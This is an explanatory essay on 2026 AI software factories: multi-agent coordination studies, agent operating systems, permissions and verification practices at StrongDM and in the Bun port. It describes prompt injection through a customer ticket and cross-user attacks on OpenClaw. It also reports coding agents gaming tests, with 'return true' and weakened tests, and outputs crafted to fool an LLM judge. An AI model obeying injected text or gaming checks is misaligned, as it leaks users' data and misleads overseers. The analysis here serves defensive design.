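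Two screenshots cannot show how a million lines of code were made, and Lin's follow-up weakens the claim that the browser was built from scratch. The agents had used some outside libraries for parts they could have written themselves. Lin blames the instructions and says a later run with a list of forbidden libraries corrected this. He doesn't say how much of the first browser relied on outside libraries.

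The failing CI may have resulted from the design. When Cursor required every commit to be fully correct, one typo could halt the system as many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. The team therefore accepted a small, steady rate of errors, much as Lopopolo's team at OpenAI let few checks block a merge. Lin suggests that an agent could regularly copy the code to a separate branch and repair it before release. This postpones the check until the end, when somebody still has to establish that the whole program works. Among the projects in the January post, Lin attributes the code that Cursor did merge to "a long-running agent", in the singular, which made video rendering 25 times faster.

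### Traces on a shared board

*Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes agents that coordinate through a board, such as GitHub's, containing issues, pull requests and check results. This applies stigmergy, the indirect coordination that ants achieve without a planner by leaving chemical trails for other ants to follow. A developer sets up the factory by giving a coding agent a 1,400-word prompt. Agents then run on a schedule, with the board as their only memory.

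On each run, an agent reads the board, looks for something that fits its role, and leaves a result for others to find. In the missing-row example, a quality agent might notice that exports lose a row and file an issue with the evidence. An implementation agent would find the issue on its next run and open a pull request, which a review agent would examine. A manager agent, which also runs on a schedule, assigns tasks through the board and adjusts the other agents' models and schedules to stay within the budget. In Anthropic's compiler project, lock files, notes and failing tests guided later agents in a similar way.

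Agents follow wrong traces as readily as right ones. If the quality agent misunderstands the export and reports a bug that does not exist, another agent may "fix" it, and a third may write tests that confirm the new behaviour. *Instant Software Factories* therefore combines the board with a merge gate. By default, a change to software that users install needs passing checks, an independent review of its latest version and a person's approval.

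### Several agents against one

A large team of agents that produces a compiler or a browser is still a poor use of money if a single agent could have done as well for the same price. Any such comparison depends on how the team is organized. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents build ten web applications under ten arrangements. Changing only the arrangement could move the score by more than 30 points out of 100 and double the time taken. Pipelines, in which an architect agent hands over to backend, frontend and testing agents in turn, did best overall, while heavy supervision by a manager agent lowered scores.

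That ranking is not reliable for every model. On a messaging application, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 94 with a manager and 91 in a pipeline, while DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 81 with a manager and 90 in a pipeline. With only 100 runs for 100 combinations of project and arrangement, chance could account for many such differences. Still, in the most successful arrangement, agents mostly work one after another. None of the ten arrangements used a lone agent.

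A team of agents usually uses more computation than a single agent, and may do better for that reason alone. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) allowed teams and single agents the same total number of steps. Across 260 combinations of model, task and team design, the effect of using a team depended mainly on the task. Teams did 57–81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents can research separate questions at the same time. They did 39–70% worse at planning in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, every team design did worse, by 2–15%.

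The coding result is weaker than it may appear from the number 260, because each combination ran only 20 of the bug reports and no models beyond GPT-5 were tested. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce scores when a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If this holds generally, teams of agents should become less useful as models improve.

Agents that work as equal partners can do particularly badly. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents one feature each, both touching the same code, let them message each other, and merged their changes at the end. It compared these pairs with a lone agent assigned both features. Over 652 tasks, the pairs succeeded 30% less often on average. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded on only 25% of tasks, about half the lone agent's rate. Messages reduced merge conflicts but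 did not make success more likely. Agents left questions unanswered, broke promises about what they would change, and misjudged what their partners were doing. The test equalized the workload but not the cost, and it provides little evidence about teams with a planner.

The most direct evidence on newer models comes from *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026). The paper compares Codex with and without permission to start subagents, which are agents that receive part of the task from a main agent and report back to it. The tasks were 30 drawn at random from ProgramBench and 30 from NL2Repo, where agents write a Python library from a specification. Scores are the percentage of hidden tests passed.

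| Model and tasks | One agent | With subagents | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7 | 70.6 | 3.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2 | 77.4 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5 | 71.0 | 3.1 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5 | 84.2 | 2.6 times |

Over half of the 4.7-point gain in the last row comes from one task, on which the single agent scored 13.0 and the team 87.7. Two runs of the same setup on one ProgramBench task differ by about 7 points on average, so the smaller gains could easily be noise. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. After $3 per ProgramBench task, GPT-5.6 Sol alone had passed 67.6% of the tests, while the teams had not yet produced a testable program.

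Subagents seemed more useful on hard tasks. On 16 difficult ProgramBench tasks, they added 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. This decline fits the pattern that Kim and colleagues found, though it did not appear on the random tasks. Lyu and colleagues attribute much of the gain with GPT-5.6 Sol to checking. ProgramBench gives agents the original program to run, but GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped before thoroughly comparing its own version with the original. Instructing the single agent to try out the original program's whole interface before writing code raised its average by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%, compared with a 275% cost increase for subagents.

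These averages overstate the instruction's effect on a typical task. The median gain was 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for subagents, so a few tasks account for most of the benefit. The instruction did little for the two newer models, and most real projects have no reference program for the agent to try out. Telling the agent to check every example in the specification was tested on four NL2Repo tasks and lowered its score on all four.

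*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result on all 200 ProgramBench tasks, using its own harness. Teams scored higher than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much, and the experiment did not compare them at equal budgets. Workers helped most by investigating the original program before anyone wrote code. A team that used workers only for this scored as well as one that used them throughout, at half the cost. Using a cheap model for these workers still provided 47.5% of the gain for 13.9% of the extra cost. When workers on the cheap model wrote the code, the team did worse than a strong agent alone.

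The two experiments had different results on where teams help most, since Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy tasks. Their single agent made only about 20 tool calls per task, so it may have stopped too early even on easy ones.

Teams are not reliably faster, either. In the same experiment, teams took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as a single agent if the lead waited for its workers, and 1.4 to 3.1 times as long if it kept working. Lyu and colleagues found that teams saved about seven minutes on NL2Repo, where the tests check separate modules, but no time on ProgramBench with the same model. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code with and without parallel subagents on 354 tasks. Subagents helped most on long tasks and often had no effect or did harm on short ones. Runs with subagents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many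 tokens.

None of these tasks is as large as a compiler that takes two weeks to build, and teams may help more at that scale. Lyu and colleagues let agents work for many hours on three hard tasks. On a program for viewing differences between files, the team did clearly better than the single agent, even at equal cost. The team spread its code over 22 files, while the single agent put all 7,728 lines in one. The two showed no clear difference on a tool for compressing style sheets, and the team finished 20 points behind on a compiler for the language Solidity.

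Some of the benefit of subagents may come from starting with an empty conversation. When the experimenters cleared a single agent's conversation every three hours and let it continue from its existing code, it progressed faster during the first hour than an agent that kept its history. This happened in all six comparisons, although the two agents usually ended up close together.

Part of the team's loss on the Solidity compiler came from one edit. The main agent added code that rejected any string followed by a line break, a pattern that occurs in every import statement. It then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, and did not notice the error. In a separate trial, a team rebuilt a Lua interpreter, with a different agent assigned to each of the nine standard libraries. The team's interpreter failed 76 tests that a single agent's version passed, and 69 of these depended on a connection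 between the libraries and the core that no agent had been asked to build.

*AsynCodeBench* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured such connections directly. It uses 19 tasks from real projects, with a separate test for each of 52 places where one agent's code relies on another's. Of ten models, six did better in their best team arrangement than alone, and four did worse. In one arrangement, where a manager could give feedback but not change the code, teams passed 48.0% of the ordinary tests on average but got only 18.8% of the connections right. In 26 of that arrangement's 190 runs, the combined code passed at least 80% of the ordinary tests although none of the connections worked.

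## Agent operating systems: scheduling, memory and permissions

Even agents that divide their work well compete for the same model, tools and files. AIOS, an agent operating system that a group at Rutgers University first published in March 2024, uses a kernel to allocate these resources. *AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the system in enough detail to follow a single request from start to finish.

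### One request through the AIOS kernel

In AIOS, agents call the model and tools through a kernel, a layer of ordinary code between the agents and the computer's operating system, rather than directly as in most agent frameworks. For example, an agent fixing the missing spreadsheet row would go through the kernel to have the model find where the export code stops counting, and then again to run a test.

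1. **System call.** The kernel breaks the agent's query into system calls, each for one kind of work. The question for the model becomes a call named `llm_generate`.
2. **Scheduler.** The scheduler keeps separate queues for the model, memory, storage and tools, and adds the call to the model's queue. Other agents can run tools in the meantime.
3. **Context manager.** The model starts generating an answer. If the agent's turn ends before the answer is complete, the context manager saves the unfinished output and another agent's call runs. Later it reloads the output and the model continues from the same point. With a commercial model that returns only text, the context manager saves the text so far. With a model on the operator's own machine, it can also save the alternative continuations that were still in play.
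4. **Memory and storage managers.** The answer goes into the agent's history. Each agent has a fixed block of the computer's main memory, small enough for its contents to fit in the model's context window. Once the block is 80% full, the memory manager moves the items that the agent has used least to disk, where the storage manager keeps them.
5. **Tool manager.** The test becomes another call, `tool_run`. The tool manager checks that the parameters have the right format and counts how many copies of the tool are already running. If the tool is at its limit, the manager moves on to the next request in the queue that can run.
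6. **Access manager.** If the agent requests another agent's history, the access manager looks up whether it belongs to a group with that right. Deletions and other irreversible operations need the user's confirmation.

### Taking turns on one model

Pausing a half-finished answer is useful when a long call delays short ones. Suppose three agents call the model at the same moment, and their calls need 8, 2 and 2 seconds. In arrival order, the calls finish after 8, 10 and 12 seconds, an average of 10. If they take two-second turns instead, starting with the long call, the short calls finish after 4 and 6 seconds and the long one after 12. The average falls to about 7.3 seconds, ignoring the time needed to save and reload the long call, but the agent with the long call waits four seconds longer.

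Taking turns can also increase the average time calls take to finish. Three four-second calls run in arrival order would finish after 4, 8 and 12 seconds, an average of 8. With two-second turns, they would finish after 8, 10 and 12 seconds, an average of 10.

Mei and colleagues compared the two policies on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that ran on one graphics card and handled one request at a time. Up to 250 agents competed for the model while working on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems.

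| | Total time (minutes) | Average wait (minutes) | 90% of waits were below (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AIOS | 152.1 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| AIOS, arrival order | 74.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| AIOS, taking turns | 77.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

AIOS halved the total time, but round-robin scheduling, in which requests take turns, did not contribute to this. Handling requests in arrival order gave a slightly shorter total time and average wait, and round-robin shortened only the longest waits. Mei and colleagues attribute the difference to the overhead of switching between requests. Another possible reason is that HumanEval's problems are too similar in length for taking turns to help.

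The large gain seems to come from simply having a queue. Without AIOS, agents sent prompts whenever they were ready, and a prompt that didn't fit in the GPU's memory failed and had to be resent. A plain queue in front of the model might have done nearly as well as AIOS.

The headline result, 2.1 times the throughput, comes from the same model and benchmark with a different type of agent. Throughput here means system calls per second, whether or not the answers were right. With AIOS, total time and average wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents as it rose from 250 to 2,000; without AIOS, they grew faster. The experimenters duplicated the benchmark's 164 problems to keep that many agents busy.

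A separate test with GPT-4o-mini checked whether AIOS makes agents worse at their tasks. Across five types of agent and four benchmarks, scores with AIOS were the same or slightly higher. The simplest type solved 50.6% of HumanEval with AIOS and 48.8% without it, a difference of three problems. On SWE-Bench-Lite, which consists of real bug reports, no agent solved more than 5.9%, with or without AIOS. Mei and colleagues credit the small gains to clearer prompts, format checks and fewer conflicts over tools.

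This is weak evidence about software factories in 2026, because the models are from 2024 and nearly all the improvement is in how quickly an overloaded machine responds. Factories that use a hosted model leave queueing to the provider, and are more likely to hit a spending limit or request cap than to fill a graphics card. The evaluation covered benchmark scores, speed and scale, but did not test whether the access manager keeps agents out of one another's data.

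### Moving text in and out of the context window

AIOS's memory manager applies an idea that MemGPT introduced in 2023. MemGPT moves text out of the context window and back, so the model can work with more text than the window holds. This resembles paging, in which an ordinary operating system moves inactive pages of memory to disk and back. *Agent Centric Operating System* (2024), a review of the field, calls MemGPT's technique virtual context management. An agent that has read 40 files to find the missing row might keep two in the window and leave the others outside, where it can look them up again.

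The comparison with paging fails when the system has moved out text the model needs. When a program refers to a page that is on disk, the processor detects this and the operating system loads the page. A model doesn't refer to text by address, so nothing detects that a necessary passage is missing. If the rule that every export needs a test on its last row is no longer in the window, the model may write the change without the test. Systems that summarize old text to save space have the same problem. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agents lost standing rules this way.

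Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that a tool error or a planted instruction may survive in a summary and influence the agent long after the original text is gone. A factory that relies on such summaries to improve with experience would then learn the error.

Researchers have since worked on other parts of the kernel separately. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) cites MemOS, which manages agents' memory; Crab, which saves and restores their sandboxes; and AgentCgroup, which controls their use of the machine's resources. *LiteCUA* (2025), an agent that operates a computer, is built on AIOS.

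### What practitioners run

Gas Town, which the programmer Steve Yegge released in January 2026, is the best-known system that developers run to manage many coding agents. Its agents have fixed roles, such as the Mayor, which coordinates the work, and the Polecats, which write code. Each agent keeps its identity and mailbox when its session is discarded. A companion program called Beads records each piece of work in git, alongside the code, so if an agent crashes, a new session can read the record and continue. AIOS saves a half-finished answer, whereas Gas Town saves only the assignment, which is probably more useful for a job that takes hours.

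According to Gas Town's documentation, managing 4 to 10 agents by hand is chaotic, while the system scales "comfortably to 20-30 agents". This is the developer's claim, and no test of it has been published. In the launch post, *Welcome to Gas Town*, Yegge tells most developers not to use the system. He divides developers into eight stages and says that only those who already run ten or more agents by hand are ready, or perhaps very brave people who run three to five.

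The few outside accounts are anecdotes. In a Hacker News discussion of *Welcome to Gas Town*, the user vessenes reports spending about 15 hours with an early version. He thought the division into roles was about right, including the use of a single agent to handle all merges. That agent could become a bottleneck, as Cursor's integrator did with hundreds of workers, although Gas Town is meant for far fewer. He also noted that users have to accept losing work and rewriting whole subsystems. In another thread there, a user complains that Beads has grown to 275,000 lines that no person fully understands and that Yegge is proud of never having looked at its code, which would make Beads itself the product of a dark factory.

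Cost is a concern because Gas Town has agents make many decisions that AIOS handles in ordinary code. *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town*, a blog post, observes that every decision requires an agent to use tokens. The only available figure comes from a short article, *Steve Yegge's Gas Town Reveals Agent Orchestration Design Patterns* (2026), which mentions thousands of dollars a month in model fees but doesn't say for how much work.

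Yegge has moved on from Gas Town to a successor, Gas City. His talk *From Vibe Code to Fleet Mode* (2026) presents it as a toolkit developers can use to build their own orchestrators. According to Gas Town's project page, about 17,800 GitHub users had starred Gas Town and 1,200 had starred Gas City by August 2026, though stars measure interest rather than use.

OpenClaw has attracted far more attention, with over 360,000 stars by May 2026. It is a personal assistant, not a software factory. It runs in the background on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack (Liu, Yao and colleagues, *AgentOS*, 2026). It can change files, run commands, manage a calendar and browse the web. It keeps its memory in text files, wakes up on a schedule, and gains abilities through skills, which are packages of instructions and programs that anyone can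 publish.

Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 registered security vulnerabilities in OpenClaw since its release in November 2025, five of them critical. They also report that the security service VirusTotal found hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. More people look for faults in popular software, so the count doesn't prove that OpenClaw is less secure than its rivals. Nobody seems to have published an independent measurement of how often OpenClaw or Gas Town completes its tasks, or what a completed task costs.

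### Which proposals exist as working systems

Proposals for agent operating systems have multiplied since 2025, but many have not been built. The review *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) finds that the proposals have not converged on a common design.

Two unrelated papers from 2026 use the name AgentOS, and both present designs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting AgentOS*, propose dividing the context window's contents into slices by meaning, moving whole slices in and out of the window, and periodically pausing all agents to reconcile their information about the task. They expect the overhead of reconciling to grow with the square of the number of agents, so adding agents would eventually do more harm than good. The paper includes a chart in which AgentOS outperforms existing frameworks, but it reports no implementation or experiment that could have produced the values.

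The other AgentOS, by Liu and colleagues, would replace the desktop with a single interface for speech and text. Its most practical idea is rollback. An agent told to clean up a workspace might delete project files, so the system would take frequent snapshots and restore the last good one if that happened. Rollback could undo a deletion but could not recall a sent email.

*Qualixar OS* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an implemented system that designs a team of agents for each task, chooses their models, has other models judge the result, and redesigns the team if the judges reject it. The system solved all 20 tasks in a test that Bhardwaj wrote, but these were questions of fact, arithmetic and probability that required no work with files. He also credits much of the result to the underlying model. The reported cost of $0.000039 per task is strangely low. Even at an assumed price of ten cents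 per million tokens, it would buy fewer than 400 tokens, which is hard to reconcile with designing a team, running it and judging the result.

Bhardwaj also tested the claim that the system improves itself. In a simplified simulation with ten tasks, the average score fell from 0.564 to 0.519 over three rounds of redesign. The decline was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.578), and Bhardwaj reports it as a negative preliminary result. The full system has not yet been tested this way, so there is no evidence that its central loop works.

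SchedCP has better measurements, but it solves the opposite problem. Agents use it to improve the scheduler of Linux, an ordinary operating system. The scheduler decides which program gets the processor, and its default policy doesn't account for what each program is for. In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) first asked Claude Code to write a simple scheduler with no special help. One of three attempts succeeded, taking 33 minutes and costing $6, and for some workloads its code ran slower than the default. SchedCP then gave agents performance data, a library of existing schedulers, and a series of checks on their output.

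With this harness, agents made the Linux kernel compile 1.79 times as fast as under the default policy by choosing and adjusting existing schedulers. For a second task, with 39 short jobs and one long one, they wrote a scheduler that starts the longest job first, so that it isn't left running alone at the end. This cut average latency by 20%. Writing a scheduler now took 2.5 minutes and cost $0.45. Zheng and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary, since it covers a few workloads on two machines with three runs each. In *MorphSched* (2026), agents address the same problem by generating complete schedulers.

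The checks in SchedCP are the part most relevant to agent operating systems, and none of them relies on the agent being careful. Agents never get full control of the machine. Linux's verifier rejects programs that could corrupt memory or run forever, and further analysis checks for jobs that would never get a turn. SchedCP then tests the scheduler in a virtual machine, deploys it gradually, and reverts to the old one if performance drops.

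### Why permissions belong outside the model

A conventional kernel can isolate programs because the processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode, in which they cannot read one another's memory or reach a device without going through the kernel. Text in a document that a program opens does not change what the kernel permits.

A context window has no such boundary. The developer's instructions, the customer's ticket, the code and the output of tools all reach the model as text, and the model may follow an instruction in any of them. Suppose the ticket about the missing row contains a line telling whoever handles it to attach the customer list to the reply. A conventional ticket program would store and display that line, but an agent might carry it out. This is known as prompt injection. The developer can add a rule against sending out customer data, which may help, but the rule is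 also only text in the window. Processors defend against a similar attack by not running anything stored in areas of memory that the system has marked as data. Pirch and colleagues note that language models have no dependable equivalent.

The analogy's usefulness for security therefore depends on the role it gives the model. Ge and colleagues made the model the kernel, which is the weakest choice for security. AIOS treats the model as a processor core and checks permissions in code. Pirch and colleagues compare it to an untrusted user who may fall for any trick, so the kernel must check every request. This is the safest assumption because the protection still holds when the model is manipulated. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) likewise assumes that models may be manipulated and requires fixed, predictable enforcement around them.

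Deployed agents lack many of the mechanisms of a conventional operating system. Li, Huang and colleagues looked for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks in current agents. Only 11 had a full equivalent and 65 were missing, mostly protections such as separate privilege levels, resource limits and logs that the agent cannot alter. Because some of these judgements depend on interpretation, the researchers also ran 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to check 25 of the mechanisms. The results matched the analysis for 16 mechanisms, made the description of seven more precise, and overturned the judgement on two.

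Two findings matter particularly for a factory. Individual tools checked permissions, but no check covered all of the agent's actions, so an action that one tool refused could still go through another. Subagents also inherited the permissions of the agent that started them, so a worker assigned to read a log file may have the same permissions as the agent that plans the project. The experiments tested whether a boundary exists and did not measure how often an attack would get past it.

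Many developers respond by sandboxing the entire agent. This protects the computer but doesn't protect the agent's users and tasks from one another. Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three similar agents, counting an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw with its recommended settings. NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a locked-down container, stopped four of the five attacks on the host system but none of the five that crossed between users or skills. All four agents let one user obtain another's data. Repeating the tests on one agent with two other models, including GPT-5.5, gave largely the same results, so a better model is probably not enough to prevent these attacks.

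Ordinary operating systems can provide some of the missing separation. In *Quine*, for example, each agent runs as a separate process with its own protected memory. It also matters where the checks run. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that a leading toolkit for governing agents runs in the same process as the agents, so a fault in one can affect the other. Separate processes do not protect the customer list from a single agent that has access to it and reads a hostile ticket.

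Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool or skill a fresh context with only the text it needs, and labelling text by its origin, so that code outside the model can refuse a sensitive action that an untrusted document prompted. *AOHP* (2026) builds a version of this into Android, where the operating system tracks sensitive values as they move between apps. These restrictions make an agent less convenient, since it is useful partly because it can combine whatever it has read.

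Abnormal's Nora agent runs in a sandbox, which is a simpler protection. A hidden instruction in a ticket could not make the agent use a cloud credential that the sandbox does not contain. But the agent's job is to write code, and a permission system that allows a correct repair of the export will also allow one that adds a back door, which only a check of the change itself can detect.

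## Deciding that code works when nobody reads it

Factories mostly rely on tests to check changes, and agents often write both the tests and the code. Suppose a customer wants cancelled orders removed from a sales report, and the agent takes this to mean returned orders. It writes code that removes returned orders and a test that checks they are gone. The test passes, but the customer still sees cancelled orders, and nothing in the factory reveals the mistake because the code and the test are based on the same misunderstanding. An agent can also make a test pass without doing the work, by weakening the test or writing code that handles only the test's data.

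Tests are stronger evidence when their expected results come from outside the factory. Anthropic's compiler agents could compare their results with GCC's, and a team that rewrites an existing program can check against the old version and its tests. A new product usually has no such reference, so the factory has to check the software against a description of what users want.

### A factory whose code nobody reviews

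The security company StrongDM has published the best-known attempt to work without a reference. Three people, including co-founder Justin McCarthy, started its AI team in July 2025. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes two rules for the team's factory: people must not write code, and they must not review it. According to StrongDM's announcement, people still define what the system should do, which scenarios it has to handle and which constraints matter, and agents do the rest.

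StrongDM's product manages people's permissions across several connected services, according to *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026). Willison writes that security software is the last thing he would expect a company to build from unreviewed code.

The team began with ordinary tests, and the agents took shortcuts. McCarthy's example is `return true`, a line that makes a function return "yes" for every input. If a function is supposed to decide whether an employee may open a folder, and the only test checks an employee who has permission, `return true` passes the test but lets everyone else open the folder too. More tests would catch this shortcut, but agents can also rewrite any test in the codebase.

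The team therefore turned to scenarios, which describe something a user does from start to finish, such as joining the finance department and getting access to its spreadsheets. The team often keeps scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents cannot see them. This copies a practice from machine learning, where developers hold back part of their data to check that a model works on examples it wasn't trained on. Willison compares testing with these held-out scenarios to hiring an outside team to test the product aggressively, which is expensive but very effective.

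Hiding the scenarios does not make them a fully independent test, because the agents revise the software until it does well on them, and each result gives the agents some information about them. Machine-learning developers face the same problem when they choose among many models by their scores on one held-out set, since the winner may suit that set unusually well. A scenario is most informative the first time the agents' code runs against it, so a factory like this needs a steady supply of new ones. McCarthy shows an interface for curating machine-generated scenarios but does not say how often the team replaces them.

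Testing permissions on other companies' services raises a practical problem, since thousands of trial runs would exceed the services' usage limits and could set off their abuse detection. StrongDM had agents build imitations of Okta (which handles company logins), Jira (tickets), Slack (messages) and Google's Docs, Drive and Sheets. Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, describes roughly this method:

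1. The team gives an agent the public documentation of a service's API, the set of requests that other programs can send to it.
2. The agent builds a self-contained program that answers those requests as the real service would.
3. It adds a simplified user interface.
4. The team checks the imitation against popular client libraries, which are packages that developers use to connect to the real service. The goal is for all of their functions to work with the imitation.

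Simulated employees then go through thousands of scenarios an hour. The team can also provoke failures that would be dangerous in a live service and, according to StrongDM's *Techniques*, replay a test under identical conditions.

The client libraries are a partial outside check on the imitations, because developers wrote them to work with the real services, but they cover only the requests they make. If the real Okta took a few minutes to cut off a dismissed employee and the imitation did so at once, the product could pass every scenario and still leave the employee with access for those minutes. McCarthy reports no comparison between the imitations and the live services.

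### What a satisfaction score measures

Some of StrongDM's software contains agents of its own, so it may behave differently on each run, and one pass or failure means little. The team replaced pass and fail with a score called satisfaction, which often relies on a language model as judge:

satisfaction = runs judged likely to satisfy the user / all observed runs

The score depends on the judge as well as on the software. Let *g* be the share of runs that really are good, *a* the share of good runs that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of bad runs that it accepts. Then

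measured satisfaction = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *b*

McCarthy gives no error rates for the judge, so the rates in this example are invented. If 90% of runs are good, and the judge accepts 98% of good runs and 30% of bad ones, measured satisfaction is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.912, or 91.2%. Out of 1,000 runs, the judge wrongly rejects 18 and wrongly accepts 30. The score is close to the true 90% because the wrong rejections offset most of the wrong acceptances.

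The score becomes less accurate once agents work to raise it. They learn about the 88 rejected runs, 70 of which are bad, but they aren't told that the judge also accepted 30 bad runs. Agents can raise the score by fixing a rejected bad run, or by changing it so that the judge accepts it even though it is still bad, for instance by displaying a message that access has been removed when it has not. A factory that keeps the changes that score best will accumulate both kinds, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

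Suppose that after many rounds the software is no better, but the judge now accepts 90% of its bad runs. Measured satisfaction rises to 97.2%. A team that corrected this figure using the judge's original error rates would conclude that 98.8% of runs were good, when the true share was still 90%. Repeating each scenario many times would help only if the judge's mistakes were random rather than the same on every run.

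People could guard against this without reading any code by regularly grading a random sample of runs, including accepted ones, and estimating *a* and *b* again. McCarthy does not say whether StrongDM does this, or whether the judge is a different model from the one that writes the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that testing is useful because the tester differs from the author, and that they differ less when one model does both jobs.

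An average also counts all failures equally. Software that manages file permissions might make a new employee wait for access to a folder, which is a nuisance, or let a dismissed employee keep access to the customer list, which is a security breach. Each counts as one unsatisfactory run, so even if 99% of runs are satisfactory, the other 1% could all be breaches.

McCarthy also says that a factory spending less than $1,000 a day on tokens per engineer has room for improvement. This benchmark doesn't measure results, and over 20 working days it comes to $20,000 a month per engineer. Willison finds the methods far less interesting at that price, because a company would need very profitable products to cover it. His own $200-a-month subscription gives him plenty of room to experiment, though he does not run a swarm of simulated testers around the clock.

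StrongDM's February releases show outsiders how its factory works but not how good the output is. McCarthy's account contains no satisfaction score, no count of defects or escapes, and no comparison with reviewed code. The team also published cxdb, a store for agents' conversation histories with about 32,000 lines of code that anyone can inspect, and a detailed specification of its coding agent, Attractor, without the code. The demonstrations Willison saw establish that the system ran, but they cannot show how often it fails for customers.

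### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs and packages JavaScript code outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory themselves. In May 2026 he had agents translate it into Rust, a process described in detail in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). The agents used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and uses it to run Claude Code. Sumner, an Anthropic employee, discloses these ties and is the source of most of the figures.

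Bun's worst bugs came from using memory after releasing it, releasing it twice, or never releasing it. These mistakes cause crashes and memory leaks, in which a program takes up more and more memory. Rust's compiler rejects the first two mistakes in code that it can fully check, and Rust normally releases memory automatically.

The port had an outside reference because Bun's tests are in TypeScript, not Zig, so the team could run the same tests on both versions. On Linux the suite has about 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner also had the agents translate as literally as possible, so that reviewers could compare each Rust file with its original. The Zig code came to 535,496 lines without comments, in 1,448 files. The work took 11 days and about 50 workflows, each a loop that handed out tasks of one kind, reviewed the results and applied corrections:

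1. **Guides.** Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote down the result. Other agents examined every field in Bun's data structures and recorded how long its memory had to last.
2. **Trial.** Agents translated three files before they attempted the rest.
3. **Translation.** For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. None of the code worked at this point.
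4. **Compilation.** The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and up to 64 agents worked through them.
5. **Tests.** Agents got basic commands running and then repaired whatever made tests fail. Within two days of the first CI run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.
6. **Merge.** On 14 May the whole suite passed on all six platforms. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the change.

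The reviewing agents used the same model as the agents that wrote the code, but they started with an empty conversation, so they saw each change without the reasoning behind it. Their instructions were to assume that the change was wrong. In one case, a reviewer caught a fault in code that compiled and looked plausible. The code called a library to close a pipe (a channel between programs) and then immediately released the pipe's memory. The library finishes closing a pipe slightly later, so it would have used memory that no longer belonged to the pipe and then released it a second time. Sumner shows two more faults that reviewers caught, but does not report how many they missed or how often they objected to correct code.

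Bun was not quite a dark factory, because Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and had Claude change their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, for example, agents ran git commands that disrupted one another's work, so he banned those commands. He also checked the reviewers' findings and read a lot of the Rust code beside the Zig original. But he cannot have read most of the port, which added 1,009,272 lines, or nearly 92,000 a day.

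The tokens used before the merge would have cost an outside customer around $165,000, or about 31 cents per original line. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, though nobody can check that without repeating the job. A commenter in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a thread on the Zig forum Ziggit, objects that a conventional rewrite would have produced code in the normal Rust style. The agents' code still follows Zig's patterns, so the full cost must include the cleanup. Sumner agrees that the cleanup is still to come.

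### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, which are faults that the Zig version did not have, and reported that the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. He describes four in detail:

| What changed in the port | Effect | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| A step of real work ended up inside a debugging check | Live updates of some React pages broke | Only in release builds, which leave out such checks |
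| Rust stops on a stray final byte that the Zig code ignored | Reading certain text crashed the program | Only with one text encoding and an odd number of bytes |
| A temporary value of 64 stayed in place of 2,048 | The limit on stored filenames fell from 8.4 million to 270,272 | Only in projects with very many files |
| Bun processed colour codes after inserting text, not before | A stray "r" followed package names | Only in one interactive command |

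Each fault appeared only under particular circumstances, and the suite evidently had no test that combined those circumstances. The port had at least nineteen faults, because the count includes only those that somebody had noticed while it was available as a preview and inside Claude Code.

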